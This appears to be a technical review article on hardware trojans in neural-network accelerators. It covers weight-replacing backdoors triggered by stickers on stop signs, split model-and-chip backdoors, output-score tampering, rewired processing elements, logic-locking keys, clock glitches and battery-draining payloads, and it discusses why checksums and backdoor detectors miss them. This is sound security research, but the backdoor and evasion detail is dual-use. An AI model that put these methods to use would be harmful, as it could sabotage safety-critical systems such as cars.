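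The method changes only the last layer. The attacker chooses a neuron just before this layer and designs the mark to make that neuron respond very strongly. Suppose its activation is normally about 5 but rises to 100 when the mark is in the picture. Increasing the weight between this neuron and the "right of way" score by 40 would normally add only 200 to the score, but would add 4,000 when the mark is present. In the experiments, most of the changes were to weights feeding the chosen label's score.

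To find the changes, the attacker continues training the network on pictures of stop signs with and without the mark. In simplified notation, the training minimises

$$\sum_x \left[\ell(x,\ \text{stop}) + \ell(x+T,\ \text{right of way})\right] + \lambda\,\lVert\delta\rVert_p$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the network's answer is from the stated label, $x$ is a picture of a stop sign, and $x+T$ is the same picture with the mark. $\delta$ is the list of changes to the weights. The last term penalises these changes, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. After training, the attacker sorts the changes by size and keeps only as many of the largest as are needed to reach the desired success rate.

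With $p=0$, the training penalty counts the changed weights regardless of how much they change, while with $p=1$ it adds up the sizes of the changes. Counting seems the natural choice for a small backdoor, and it produced the fewest changes before conversion to 8-bit integers.

The conversion, called quantization, removes this advantage. It divides the range between the smallest and largest weight into 255 equal steps. If the weights range from −1 to 1, each step is about 0.008 and a weight of 0.2 is about 25 steps above zero. If the backdoor raises a single weight to 3, the range doubles and each step becomes about 0.016. The weight of 0.2 is then only about 13 steps above zero, even though the attacker didn't change it, so the trojan would have to replace almost every number in the layer. With $p=1$, the individual changes were too small to affect the range.

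Warnecke and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, an image network from 2014, which they trained to recognise German traffic signs. To avoid relying on the original training data, they took 30 photographs of stop signs in their own city. The number of changes for a success rate of 90% depended heavily on the size of the mark:

| Share of the picture covered by the mark | Earlier backdoor method | $p=0$, before quantization | $p=0$, after quantization | $p=1$, before and after |
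|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,339 | 139 | 43,739 | 617 |
| 2.25% | 1,092 | 13 | 43,739 | 80 |
| 4% | 87 | 3 | 43,739 | 63 |
| 6.25% | 60 | 2 | 43,739 | 7 |

A larger mark excites the chosen neuron more strongly, so smaller changes to the weights are enough. But people are more likely to notice a larger sticker on a road sign.

With a mark covering 2.25% of the picture, three networks with larger final layers needed between 499 and 654 changes, compared with 80 for VGG-16. A network for recognising 2,622 people needed only five, but its mark covered 7% of the picture. The number of changes doesn't depend only on the size of the network, so a manufacturer of the trojan would have to guess how much storage to include for them.

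### Inside a commercial accelerator

Warnecke and colleagues used a ZCU104 board and the DPU from Xilinx's Vitis AI software, an accelerator design that customers can load onto an FPGA. The version they chose has about 1.1 megabytes of on-chip memory for weights, activations and offsets, so a network like VGG-16 has to be loaded in portions. For each portion, the DPU receives an instruction containing the address of the data in the shared memory. The DPU has no information about which network or layer the data belong to.

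The trojan sits in the unit that fetches these portions. It compares the address in each instruction with a list of addresses from the attacker. If an address matches, the trojan substitutes its own numbers while the unit copies the data into on-chip memory. The later circuits then calculate with the replacement weights. The trojan replaces a whole 16-byte line even if only one weight in it has to change, which keeps the circuit simple. Changing 30 weights therefore takes at most 480 bytes of replacement data.

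This trojan replaces the weights every time the DPU runs the target network, whether or not the sign carries the mark. The altered network itself recognises the mark, so the attacker does not have to build a circuit that can recognise images.

On the board, the unaltered network was right 94.49% of the time, down from 97.43% before quantization. The versions with a backdoor were also right about 94% of the time, so the trojan did not cause the loss of three percentage points. The backdoor worked less well on the board than in software. Before quantization, changing seven weights was enough for a 90% success rate. On the DPU, changing 30 weights gave a success rate of 78.15%, which levelled off at 83% after about 40 changes.

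| Measurement on the DPU | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy without the backdoor | 94.49% |
| Accuracy with the backdoor | about 94% |
| Attack success with 30 changed weights | 78.15% |
| Highest attack success | about 83% |
| Increase in circuit size | 0.24% |
| Extra processing time | none |

According to the abstract, the 30 weights are 0.069% of the network's parameters. That percentage matches only the last layer, which has about 43,700 parameters. VGG-16 has millions more in its other layers, so the backdoor changes less than 0.069% of the whole network.

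At a success rate of 78%, the network still recognises roughly one marked stop sign in five. An attacker couldn't rely on it to cause one particular accident, though it might be enough for an attacker who could wait for several opportunities. The test also used stored pictures. A sticker on a real sign would appear at different distances and angles and in changing light, which would probably lower the success rate.

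Warnecke and colleagues did not build the interface an attacker would use to program the trojan after manufacture. Instead, they loaded the replacement weights by updating the FPGA's configuration file. Anyone who can do that to a victim's device could add the entire trojan then and wouldn't need a dormant one. On an ASIC, the attack would need the programming interface, which would add to the overhead and give inspectors something else to find. The experiment is strong evidence that a small circuit can replace weights unnoticed in a commercial design, but weaker evidence that an attacker could program such a circuit years later.

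The trojan on the board also identifies the network only by memory addresses. If the owner installed a different network at the same addresses, the trojan would presumably insert the old replacements into it and might cause visible errors. Slight updates disrupt the attack less. When Warnecke and colleagues retrained three networks for another 20 rounds and applied the old backdoors, the average success rates were still between 79% and 92%. They suggest that a trojan could recognise a slightly updated network by comparing only the highest bits of its weights.

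### Why the model looks clean

A company that suspects a backdoor would find nothing by checking the model file, because the file is unaltered. Its cryptographic fingerprint matches the original's, and its weights contain no backdoor. Even if an inspector knew the mark and showed it to the network on an ordinary computer, the network would recognise the stop sign correctly.

The trojan alters the weights as they pass through it, so the altered weights exist only inside the accelerator. The attack in *HAMLOCK* changes the model file itself, where an inspector could find the alteration.

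Measuring accuracy on the accelerator doesn't help much either. Quantization usually lowers accuracy somewhat, so an engineer would have no reason to find a result of 94% suspicious. Warnecke and colleagues conclude that a tester would have to compare many of the accelerator's answers with those of the same quantized network in software. Comparing scores as well as labels should be more sensitive, because the replacement weights are active even without the mark and could change an ordinary picture's scores without changing its label. To compare scores, the tester needs software that reproduces the accelerator's rounding exactly, since otherwise even a clean chip would show small differences.

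### Searching for the most sensitive weights

Attacks on weights and activations appeared from 2018 to 2024, and much of the newer work, such as *HAMLOCK* and *FINN-Tro*, alters the accelerator's logic. Frman, Moulood and colleagues return to the weights in *Robust Stealthy High-Impact Malicious Hardware Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, a June 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They aim to find the few weights that do the most damage when corrupted, using a method they call sensitivity-based weight selection.

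The method divides each layer's weights into groups of 100. It sets all the weights in one group to zero, or reverses their signs, and measures the network's accuracy. If the accuracy falls by more than half a percentage point, the method splits the group in two and tests each half, and so on down to individual weights. This took 65 seconds on small networks, while testing every weight separately took 780 seconds. The resulting attacks did almost as much damage as those from the slower search.

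Frman and colleagues simulated the attack on five combinations of network and dataset:

| Network and task | Normal accuracy | After setting weights to zero | After reversing signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of dates (the fruit) | 91.1% | 65% | 54% |
| Heart disease | 89% | 56% | 47% |
| Clothing, fully connected network | 88.7% | 83% | 57% |
| Clothing, convolutional network | 92.7% | 56% | 12.8% |
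| Cancer in tissue images | 91.9% | 59.8% | 42.3% |

Setting weights to zero lowered the accuracy by an average of 26.7 percentage points, and reversing their signs lowered it by 48.1 points. Two of the tasks have only two possible answers, so a network with 47% or 42% accuracy is no better than guessing. Setting the same number of randomly chosen weights to zero lowered accuracy by an average of only 9.3 points.

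The results support the claim that careful selection helps in small networks, but the preprint's larger claims are not well supported. Its attacker has no access to the training or test data, yet the method needs labelled data to measure the accuracy after every change, and the experiments used a fifth of each dataset for this. An attacker could perhaps collect similar data, as Warnecke and colleagues did with their photographs of stop signs, but the preprint doesn't test how well the method would work with such data.

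The number of changes is also unclear, because the text refers to five to seven altered weights while the tables list two to twelve attacked neurons. A neuron can have hundreds of weights, so these are very different amounts of tampering. The heart disease dataset has only 303 patients, 61 of them used for testing, so the percentages from that test are rather imprecise.

The most serious gap concerns 8-bit weights. Frman and colleagues acknowledge that the trojan's effect may vary with the number format, but they did not test this. The trojan reverses a weight's sign by flipping its top bit. In floating-point numbers, that bit stores only the sign, so 5 becomes −5. In the usual 8-bit integer format, the same flip turns 5 into −123 and 100 into −28. Small weights therefore change much more than they would if only the sign reversed, and large ones change less. The weights that do the most damage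 in the preprint's simulations may therefore not be the best targets on a real accelerator. Warnecke and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacking a modern quantized network took several bit flips, so the clothing network's collapse after two changes may not carry over.

Frman and colleagues also claim that their method does more damage with less overhead than earlier trojans. They list a 30% loss of accuracy and a 0.5% overhead for the memory trojan of Zhao and colleagues. The follow-up by Hu and colleagues reports a 95% loss for ResNet-34 when the trojan zeroes 30% of the activations, with an overhead of less than 0.001% of the accelerator. The new method does less damage than the trojan in that follow-up and takes up more of the chip.

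## Wrong answers from altered logic, wiring and timing

A trojan can make a network give wrong answers even when every stored weight is correct. It alters the circuits that do the calculation, so the chip adds something extra, sends a result to the wrong place or reads it too early. Bit-flipping trojans and the weight-swapping trojan of Warnecke and colleagues change the numbers that enter the multipliers, so an engineer who could read those numbers would find the error. Reading them would not reveal a trojan that acts only after the multiplication.

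### Changing one output score

The simplest target is the set of scores at the end of the network. Suppose a car's network has three labels and sees a stop sign:

| Change to the scores | Stop | Right of way | Speed limit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 6.1 | 3.4 | Stop |
| Add 5 to "right of way" | 9.2 | 11.1 | 3.4 | Right of way |
| Subtract 5 from "stop" | 4.2 | 6.1 | 3.4 | Right of way |
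| Swap "stop" and "speed limit" | 3.4 | 6.1 | 9.2 | Speed limit |
| Add 2 to "right of way" | 9.2 | 8.1 | 3.4 | Stop |

The trojan adds the 5 after the last multiplication, so it doesn't change any weight. This has the same effect as increasing the offset $\theta$ of the "right of way" neuron by 5, but the stored offset doesn't change either. Companies can protect a model file with a checksum, a short number computed from the whole file that almost certainly changes if any bit does. The checksum would still match here, even if the accelerator recomputed it from its own memory before every image.

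To force a label, the attacker must add a constant larger than the gap between that label's score and the highest score, which is 3.1 here. If another picture scored 9.2 for "stop" and −4 for "right of way", the constant would have to be more than 13.2. An attacker with sample images can measure the largest gap and choose a constant above it. Subtraction gives the attacker less control, because the label with the second-highest score wins.

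A smaller constant can do harm without changing the answer. Software often converts the scores $z_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

By this formula, the network is 95% confident that it sees a stop sign. Adding 2 to "right of way" lowers this to 75%. A car that braked only when the network was at least 90% confident would then ignore the sign. In *Hardware Trojans for Confidence Reduction and Misclassifications on Neural Networks*, Grailoo, Leier and Pagliarini consider both lower confidence and wrong labels.

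### A trojan inserted during code generation

*FINN-Tro* used an FPGA board to test trojans that alter a network's output scores by addition, subtraction or swapping. FINN builds a separate circuit for each layer, and the trojan is in the circuit for the last one. The infected circuit collects all ten scores in a buffer instead of passing them straight on, and can alter them before the next circuit picks the highest. The attacker has to control part of the FINN software but doesn't need the user's model or training data.

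The trigger counts images. In one mode the payload acts on every fifth image, and in the other it acts on the fifth and all later ones. The experiments used one network for MNIST digits and another for CIFAR-10 photographs, both with 1-bit weights:

| Payload | Images affected | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 92.96% | 84.19% |
| Add 255 to one score | Every fifth | 76.20% | 69.80% |
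| Add 255 to one score | Fifth onwards | 10.12% | 10.00% |
| Swap two scores | Every fifth | 89.67% | 81.38% |
| Swap two scores | Fifth onwards | 74.74% | 68.97% |
| Subtract 255 from one score | Every fifth | 91.43% | 83.29% |
| Subtract 255 from one score | Fifth onwards | 84.33% | 78.84% |

The results are close to those expected from simple arithmetic. Addition makes the network give the same answer for every affected image, and that answer is right about one time in ten. If this happens to every fifth digit, the expected accuracy is 0.8 × 92.96% + 0.2 × 10.12%, or 76.4%. Swapping spoils the answers for two of the ten classes, while subtraction does so for only one.

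Without the trojan, the digit accelerator processed 737,655 images a second, and the slowest infected version was 3.5% slower. The largest slowdown in the photograph accelerator was 1.5%. The trojan needed up to 6.71% more lookup tables in the digit accelerator and up to 2.50% more in the photograph accelerator. These increases are much higher than the 0.24% that Warnecke and colleagues reported, partly because the clean digit accelerator is small, with only 13,743 lookup tables. Ten of the twelve infected designs had slightly lower power figures than the clean ones, probably because the design software arranged each circuit differently, so these figures are a poor guide to the trojan's own consumption.

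FINN's own checks failed because, at selected steps, they compare the output for a single input with a reference, and FINN resets the design before each comparison. A counter that needs five images therefore never reaches its limit. The experiment is good evidence of a gap in these checks, but a customer's basic acceptance test would catch the tested versions, since an ordinary accuracy test on the board would show that accuracy had fallen from 93% to 10%. *FINN-Tro* notes that an attacker could use a larger count or a smaller constant.

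### Using only some of the weights

A trojan can also change which weights the accelerator uses. In *Hu-Fu*, the attacker supplies both the accelerator and the software that prepares the network. The attacker trains the network so that some of its weights work by themselves as a second, malicious network.

In one version, this second network consists of the five weights that form a cross in each 3-by-3 filter. The attacker trains these weights with wrong labels, freezes them, and then trains the other four with correct labels until the complete network gives the right answers. When someone triggers the trojan, the circuits that add up the products replace the products from those four weights with zeros, so only the malicious network remains.

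For CIFAR-10, the attacker trained the cross to confuse aeroplanes with cars. The complete network was right 91.78% of the time, compared with 91.79% for a clean one. Once triggered, it swapped the labels of 92.6% of the aeroplanes and cars. A version for accelerators that add up several input channels at once succeeded only 70.4% of the time. On an FPGA, the payload needed almost no extra logic because the processing elements already had a signal for resetting results to zero.

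Unlike a trojan that adds a constant, this one lets an attacker train the network to make a specific mistake. *Hu-Fu* describes a face recognition system that normally treats one man as a stranger but, once triggered, recognises him as a particular authorised person. The weights always contain the malicious network, so nothing in memory changes when the attack begins.

### Splitting a backdoor between model and chip

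*HAMLOCK* also alters both the weights and the chip, but its model only signals that the attacker's mark is present and still gives the correct answer, which the chip then changes.

The simplest version alters a single neuron in the first layer. The attacker sets its weights to zero everywhere except where the mark will appear, so the rest of the picture has no influence on it. If $\bar{w}$ is the list of remaining weights and $\delta$ the mark's pixel values, the attacker makes

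$$\bar{w} \cdot \delta$$

as large as possible by matching their signs. The attacker then adjusts the neuron's offset so that ordinary images stay below a threshold and the mark exceeds it.

For example, suppose nine weights are each 0.2 or −0.2, and a mark has nine pixels of 1 or −1 with matching signs. The mark adds 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 to the sum, while a patch of pixels with random signs typically adds or subtracts about 0.6. With an offset of −1.5, the total is 0.3 for the mark and usually negative for anything else.

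The chip only has to check whether this total is positive. *HAMLOCK* uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, in which one bit stores the sign, so a single bit is enough. The trojan has to read that bit before ReLU turns negative totals into zero. Once it detects the mark, another small circuit raises the score of the attacker's label by increasing the score's exponent. Adding 1 to the exponent doubles the score. Doubling a negative score lowers it, so a circuit that altered only the exponent would need the score to be positive.

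Another version uses three neurons in three randomly chosen layers, since a defender might examine the first-layer neurons one by one. Because these neurons don't receive the pixels directly, the attacker compares how earlier neurons respond to 100 images with and without the mark, then adjusts the weights to widen the difference. The trojan acts only if all three activations exceed their thresholds, which makes accidental activation less likely.

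| Task | Network | Success, one neuron | Success, three neurons | Largest loss of normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | LeNet | 100% | 100% | 0.4 points |
| Traffic signs | VGG-16 | 100% | 96.8% | 1.0 points |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 100% | 97.0% | 0.7 points |
| Small photographs | VGG-16 | 100% | 93.6% | 1.8 points |
| Small photographs | ResNet-18 | 100% | 96.0% | 1.3 points |
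| Photographs, 1,000 classes | VGG-16 | 100% | 93.0% | 2.8 points |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes | ResNet-18 | 100% | 97.0% | 2.6 points |

The same models on clean hardware gave the attacker's label to at most 0.6% of marked images. An attacker with only five sample images could reach a 70% success rate using three neurons, and 500 images raised it to 98%. The circuit can also combine marks. In a test with one mark in each bottom corner, neither worked alone, but the two together succeeded every time.

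*HAMLOCK* aims at small devices with specialised chips, which often use 8-bit integers. These have no exponent, so a trojan could compare their highest bits instead. But the success rates may not carry over, because rounding would make the neurons' signals coarser and an 8-bit activation can't grow beyond its fixed range.

A checksum gives only partial protection against this attack. If the victim downloads a model that the attacker has already altered, the file matches its published checksum. If the victim sends their own model to the manufacturer, the manufacturer can alter it after the victim's last check. The weights in the finished chip would then differ from the original file, but according to *HAMLOCK*, it is practically impossible for the customer to read them back.

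### How large the added circuits are

Design software estimated the following figures for *HAMLOCK* in a 45-nanometre manufacturing process:

| Accelerator | Clean area (square micrometres) | Added area, one / three neurons | Clean power | Added power, one / three neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 157,554 | 0.05% / 0.06% | 51.6 mW | 0.02% / 0.05% |
| VGG-16 | 95,044 | 0.08% / 0.10% | 0.70 mW | 1.14% / 3.39% |
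| ResNet-18 | 2,840,087 | below 0.01% / below 0.01% | 186.7 mW | below 0.01% / 0.01% |

The trojan is the same size in all three accelerators, about 71 square micrometres for one neuron and 100 for three, so the percentages differ only because the accelerators themselves differ. VGG-16 is a far larger network than LeNet, but its accelerator is smaller and uses about one seventieth of the power. The paper attributes this to a highly optimised design that reuses the same circuits for many calculations.

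The abstract's figure of "as low as 0.01%" is therefore a best case. A 3.39% increase in power might still be hidden by normal differences between chips, as *HAMLOCK* argues, but the paper didn't test this with hardware detection methods. It claims the trojan is undetectable because the overhead is small and a tester is unlikely to trigger the trojan by chance.

### How the split attack fared against model defences

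*HAMLOCK* tested several defences against model backdoors and compared its attack with DFBA, a backdoor that lies entirely in the weights. Two of the defences, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, check whether a model contains a backdoor. Neither ever detected *HAMLOCK*'s altered model or DFBA, so these results provide little evidence about the advantage of splitting the attack. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes the network give a wrong label, and *HAMLOCK*'s altered model has no such pattern.

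IBD-PSC and TED, two defences that look for suspicious images, detected between 81% and 100% of DFBA's marked images. Against *HAMLOCK*, the highest detection rate was 26.6%, with false alarms on 27.5% of clean images, so the detector was no better than guessing. The paper's text gives the highest rate as 12.4%, which doesn't match its own results. Both defences examined the model without the altered chip, where the marked images still received the correct labels.

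A customer would more realistically test the complete device, using only its inputs and outputs. Two defences of this kind, STRIP and BBCaL, look for images whose answers behave unusually. Such detectors are commonly scored by the chance that they rank a marked image as more suspicious than a clean one, where 50% means guessing. With the trojan active, the two defences scored between 37% and 60%. They also did badly against DFBA, scoring at most 63%, so they may simply be poor tests for small marks.

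Retraining did little to stop the attack. The single-neuron versions still succeeded every time after further training or pruning, which removes parts of the network that seem unimportant. The three-neuron version succeeded between 89.5% and 96.8% of the time outside the digit test, although the paper's text gives 100% for all settings. Even training on marked images with their correct labels didn't help. The model already classified these images correctly, so there was no error to drive changes in the signalling neurons.

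### Rewiring the processing elements

A trojan can also target the connections between processing elements. An accelerator that supports several filter sizes needs switches to regroup its processing elements, and *Hardware Trojan Attacks on the Reconfigurable Interconnections of Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerators* (Yang, Hou et al., 2020) proposes a trojan that alters these connections. Yang and Hou later developed the attack further, and *Hardware Trojan Attacks on the Reconfigurable Interconnections* (Hou, Liu et al., 2024) explains it in detail.

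Their accelerator can handle filters of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 or 11 by 11 weights. For a 3-by-3 filter, it arranges the processing elements in groups of three, and each element handles one row of the filter. The trojan reverses one control bit, which sets a switch to the wrong position. Depending on the switch, the result $S_1$ of one group flows into the next, or the next group loses the results $N_3$ and $N_4$ of two of its elements:

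$$S_2' = S_2 + S_1 \qquad \text{or} \qquad S_2' = S_2 - N_3 - N_4$$

If the groups should produce 120 and 45, a wrong connection of the first kind adds the first result to the second, making it 165 instead of 45. If the three rows of the second group contribute 30, −10 and 25, losing the first two changes its result from 45 to 25. Both errors occur even though every multiplication is correct. Some switches have no effect for certain filter sizes, so the attacker must choose one that affects the victim's network.

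Hou and colleagues tested two triggers. One responds to the control word that selects a filter size, and the other to a pattern of bits in the image:

| Trigger | Accuracy, LeNet | Accuracy, AlexNet | Accuracy, VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal operation) | 98.21% | 86.82% | 90.26% |
| Control word | 8.93% | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 20-bit pattern in the image | 86.20% | 72.73% | 78.75% |

After the trojan was triggered, accuracy ranged from 8.93% to 86.20%. The abstract mistakenly gives these figures as the reduction in accuracy. With the control word as the trigger, the networks did no better than guessing. But normal operation uses the same control word, so any accuracy test with the corresponding filter size would expose the trojan.

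The image trigger is easier to hide, but shorter patterns occurred surprisingly often. A 16-bit pattern appeared in 37.53% of the CIFAR-10 images. The trojan presumably searches the whole image for the pattern, since a check at one fixed position would match random data only once in 65,536 images. A random 16-bit pattern that could start at any of the 24,576 bits in a CIFAR-10 image would appear in about 31% of images. With 20 bits the measured rate fell to 5.42%, and with 24 bits almost no image triggered the trojan.

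Only 0.45% of ordinary digit images contained the 20-bit pattern, yet LeNet lost 12 percentage points of accuracy. Accidental activations can't account for this, so the test presumably included many images altered to carry the pattern. In practice, the loss of accuracy would depend on how many such images an attacker could supply.

The trojan added 0.27% to the accelerator's lookup tables. It damages whole groups of calculations, which suits sabotage but makes it hard to force a particular label. Sun, Halak and Kazmierski, in *Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerators*, studied trojans in accelerators for three compact image networks and found that a specific set of processing elements was more vulnerable than the rest.

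Other accelerators use a systolic array, in which processing elements pass numbers to their neighbours in a steady rhythm, so an error in one element can spread to later ones. Dharavath and colleagues (2026) cover these arrays, along with accelerators for image networks and transformers, in the IEEE Micro article *Stealthy Hardware Trojans in AI Accelerators*. *FINN-Tro* cites the article as showing that trojans can severely reduce accuracy on transformer accelerators with very little extra hardware. Transformers are the type of network behind language models, so the threat would extend beyond image networks.

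### Disturbing the activation step or the clock

A trojan can also interfere after the processing elements have finished their sums. *Novel Hardware Trojan Attack on Activation Parameters of FPGA-based DNN Accelerators* (Mukherjee and Chakraborty, 2022) describes trojans that attack two accelerators by changing the parameters of the activation step. According to Hou and colleagues, these trojans are hard to detect and substantially reduce accuracy once active.

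A trojan can corrupt results by disturbing the clock, without changing the arithmetic circuits. Each clock pulse triggers the chip to store a result, and designers leave enough time between pulses for the slowest calculation. If a trojan inserts an early pulse, as in the clock-glitching attack that Lee and colleagues list, the chip stores whatever is on the wires at that moment.

Reading a sum too early can cause a large error, because additions often settle from the lowest bit to the highest. In binary, 4,095 is twelve 1s, so adding 1 turns each of them into 0 and carries a 1 into the thirteenth bit. A simple adder does this one bit at a time, and the final carry produces 4,096. If the chip stores the result just before that carry arrives, it gets 0. Modern adders are faster, but they also produce wrong values if the chip reads them too early.

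Many processing elements share one clock, so a glitch can affect every calculation that hasn't finished. Whether a calculation finishes in time depends on its numbers, the temperature and small differences between chips. An attacker would therefore find it much harder to force a chosen label this way than by adding a constant to one score. A glitch during the last layer could still change an answer.

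The converters are another weak point in accelerators that compute inside analogue memory. The weight-stealing trojan of Wu and colleagues diverts current away from all but one converter. While it is active, the other neurons in that part of the network lose their results, although the memory cells still hold the right weights. A trojan built to leak data can thus cause wrong answers even if the attacker doesn't want them.

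### Errors produced by a protective lock

In the logic-locking attack, the foundry only activates the chip with a wrong key, without adding a circuit. The key makes a locked neuron produce errors for a narrow range of values, and the choice of key determines where that range lies. If a neuron's values fall between 70 and 75 mainly when the picture shows a car, a key that places the errors in that range will spoil answers mostly for pictures of cars.

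*Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* describes an attack that finds this key by training it like one of the network's weights. The attacker keeps the actual weights fixed, assigns wrong labels to the images of one class and trains only the key. The foundry has the locked design and can buy a correctly activated chip on the open market, then use its test connections to observe the right results. It doesn't need to know the weights, but it does need suitable images of the class it wants the accelerator to misclassify.

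The experiments simulated three networks with one randomly chosen neuron locked in each. The keys targeted the digits 1 and 6, or cars and frogs in CIFAR-10:

| Network and task | Loss for 1s or cars | Loss for 6s or frogs |
|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, digits | 37.4 points | 41.9 points |
| ResNet18, photographs | 50.6 points | 65.0 points |
| ResNeXt29, photographs | 69.5 points | 78.6 points |

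The keys sometimes affected other classes too. In the digit network, the key aimed at 1s also lowered accuracy on 9s by 22 points, a drop that testing each digit separately would reveal.

The attacker had little success in choosing which wrong answer the network gave. Trying to make ResNet18 give a particular label made that label only 1.15 percentage points more common on average. For example, the share of cars labelled as trucks rose from 12.6% to 14.5%. The key controls when an error occurs but not how large it is, whereas the attackers in *HAMLOCK* and *FINN-Tro* can choose a large enough constant. The paper also notes that a single neuron probably has less influence in a much deeper network. But one locked circuit in an accelerator for such a network would handle many neurons, which could let the attacker corrupt more of them.

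It makes sense to count the attack as a hardware trojan because the key helps determine what the circuit does with any weights, and the owner normally can't inspect it. Like a set of malicious weights, though, the key could be seen as data, because replacing it with the correct key repairs the chip.

The attack mainly threatens people who buy the chip outside the designer's normal sales channels. The foundry makes more chips than the designer ordered, activates the extra ones with its own key and sells them. A chip the designer activates with the correct key doesn't contain the trojan, although a dishonest test facility that handles the activation could still insert it.

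## Draining the battery and wasting energy

A trojan can make a chip use more power while leaving every answer correct. In a server, this mostly raises the electricity bill, but in a drone, a hearing aid or a wildlife camera, it makes the battery run out sooner. Other trojans make an accelerator useless on command or wear out its circuits. Some energy attacks don't need an altered chip.

### Where a chip's power goes

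Most of the power in a busy digital chip goes into switching. When a wire changes from 0 to 1, the supply charges it, and the charge flows away to ground when the wire returns to 0. Most of the rest is leakage, a small current that passes through the transistors even when nothing switches. Together they come to

$$P = \alpha C V^2 f + V I_{\text{leak}}$$

Here $C$ is the total capacitance of the wires and transistors, which determines how much charge they hold. $\alpha$ is the share of that capacitance that charges in an average clock cycle, $V$ is the supply voltage, $f$ is the clock frequency and $I_{\text{leak}}$ is the leakage current.

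Suppose a chip has a capacitance of 6.25 nanofarads, runs at 0.8 volts and 100 MHz, and charges a tenth of its capacitance in each cycle. Switching then uses 40 milliwatts. A leakage current of 12.5 milliamps adds 10 milliwatts, for a total of 50 milliwatts.

If a trojan raised $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.125 by causing extra activity, the chip would use 10 milliwatts more. The supply voltage has a stronger effect because it is squared in the formula. Raising it by 10% would add about 9 milliwatts, even if the leakage current stayed the same.

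Designers keep $\alpha$ low by stopping the clock in idle blocks, so that almost no wires switch there. If a block will be idle for longer, they cut off its power supply, which also stops most of the leakage. A trojan can therefore waste power without doing any work of its own, by keeping idle blocks clocked or powered.

### From milliwatts to hours

A battery that stores an amount of energy $E$ lasts for a time $E/P$. For a 10 watt-hour battery, which is somewhat smaller than a typical phone's, the chip above gives these results if it is the only thing using power:

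| Added by the trojan | Total power | Battery life | Share of battery life lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 mW | 200 hours | None |
| 10 mW | 60 mW | 167 hours | 17% |
| 50 mW | 100 mW | 100 hours | 50% |

Many battery-powered devices sleep most of the time, which changes the attacker's options. For example, a camera that runs its network 1% of the time at 500 milliwatts and sleeps at 1 milliwatt uses about 6 milliwatts on average, so the same battery lasts ten weeks. If the chip stayed awake but idle between pictures, it might use 50 milliwatts instead of 1.

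| Behaviour of the trojan | Average power | Battery life |
|---|---|---|
| No trojan | 6.0 mW | 70 days |
| Adds 5 mW only while the network runs | 6.0 mW | 69 days |
| Adds 5 mW all the time | 11.0 mW | 38 days |
| Keeps the chip awake | 54.5 mW | 8 days |

For a device like this, waste during sleep matters far more than waste during computation.

### A battery trojan in an encryption design

The best-known battery-draining trojan comes from the 2010 CSAW challenge, in which Becker and colleagues altered the contest's reference encryption design. According to NYU-Poly's *Student Hackers and a Dose of Skepticism Secure Vital Hardware*, researchers turned to students for such examples because companies and governments are reluctant to share infected hardware, which leaves few real trojans to study.

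According to the abstract of the paper by Becker and colleagues, the trojan avoids detection because draining a battery has no immediate effect, but the drain makes the system less reliable in the long term.

This reasoning is convincing about the device's owner. A battery that lasts 167 hours instead of 200 looks old, and the owner will probably just replace it. The reasoning is less convincing about a test engineer, who can measure the extra current on the supply line as soon as the payload starts. The attacker could delay the payload with a trigger, or could keep the extra power within the normal differences between chips, though this second option limits the damage. If chips normally differed in power by 5%, a trojan hidden within that range would shorten the 200-hour battery life to about 190 hours.

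*A Computer Scientist's Evaluation of Publically Available Hardware Trojan Benchmarks* (Slayback, 2015) describes AES-T500, a public sample trojan in an encryption circuit whose payload only wastes power. After a particular sequence of inputs, the trojan starts rotating a register labelled "DynamicPower" by one place every clock cycle. The register contains alternating 1s and 0s, so each rotation flips every bit.

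Such a register has to be large to shorten battery life noticeably. If each bit had a capacitance of 10 femtofarads and the chip ran at 0.8 volts and 100 MHz, 128 bits would use about 0.04 milliwatts, and the 200-hour battery would run out ten minutes early. Wasting 10 milliwatts would take about 31,000 bits, which an inspector would be much more likely to notice. A small trojan can do more harm by misusing the large circuits already on the chip.

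Design software also tends to remove a payload that produces no output, because nothing uses its results. Slayback had to add an output to the AES-T500 module before the software would show its contents. *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB* (Krieg, 2023) examined 83 trojans from the same public collection and found that routine optimisation deleted the malicious logic from many of the encryption samples. Krieg rated AES-T500 as malicious but ineffective because it met none of his other three criteria: working as specified, staying hidden, and surviving the conversion from source code to circuit. Only three of the 83 trojans met all four. AES-T500 is therefore a useful illustration of the idea, but poor evidence that such a trojan would work on a real chip.

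None of these examples involves a neural network, and the contest paper is the only work on battery drain that Lee and colleagues cite. The trojans for neural hardware in the previous sections are designed to leak data or corrupt results, not to drain a battery. Someone may have built a battery-draining trojan for neural hardware, but the published case for this threat is based on an analogy with encryption chips.

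The analogy seems sound, and an accelerator may be an easier target because it has hundreds or thousands of processing elements that should be idle whenever there is no input. No one yet knows how much power a trojan could waste in them without being noticed.

### Making one neuron fire forever

The evidence is better for trojans that deny service on neural hardware by other means. Raptis and colleagues' *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* describes one that, once triggered, makes a single neuron send a pulse at every time step, whatever input it receives. In the digital version, the trojan waits until the neighbouring neurons' real pulses have passed and then inserts a false one.

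The attacker first has to find a neuron that matters. Raptis and colleagues simulated two faults in every neuron of three networks, one in which the neuron never fires and one in which it never stops firing. They counted a fault as critical if it caused at least one new error on the dataset.

| Task | Number of neurons | Critical if silent | Critical if always firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,790 | 74% | 89% |
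| Hand and arm gestures | 25,099 | 10% | 91% |
| Spoken digits | 404 | 97% | 100% |

In the gesture network, most neurons can stop firing without causing any errors, presumably because many others carry similar information. A neuron that never stops firing is harder to compensate for because its false pulses keep reaching the next layer.

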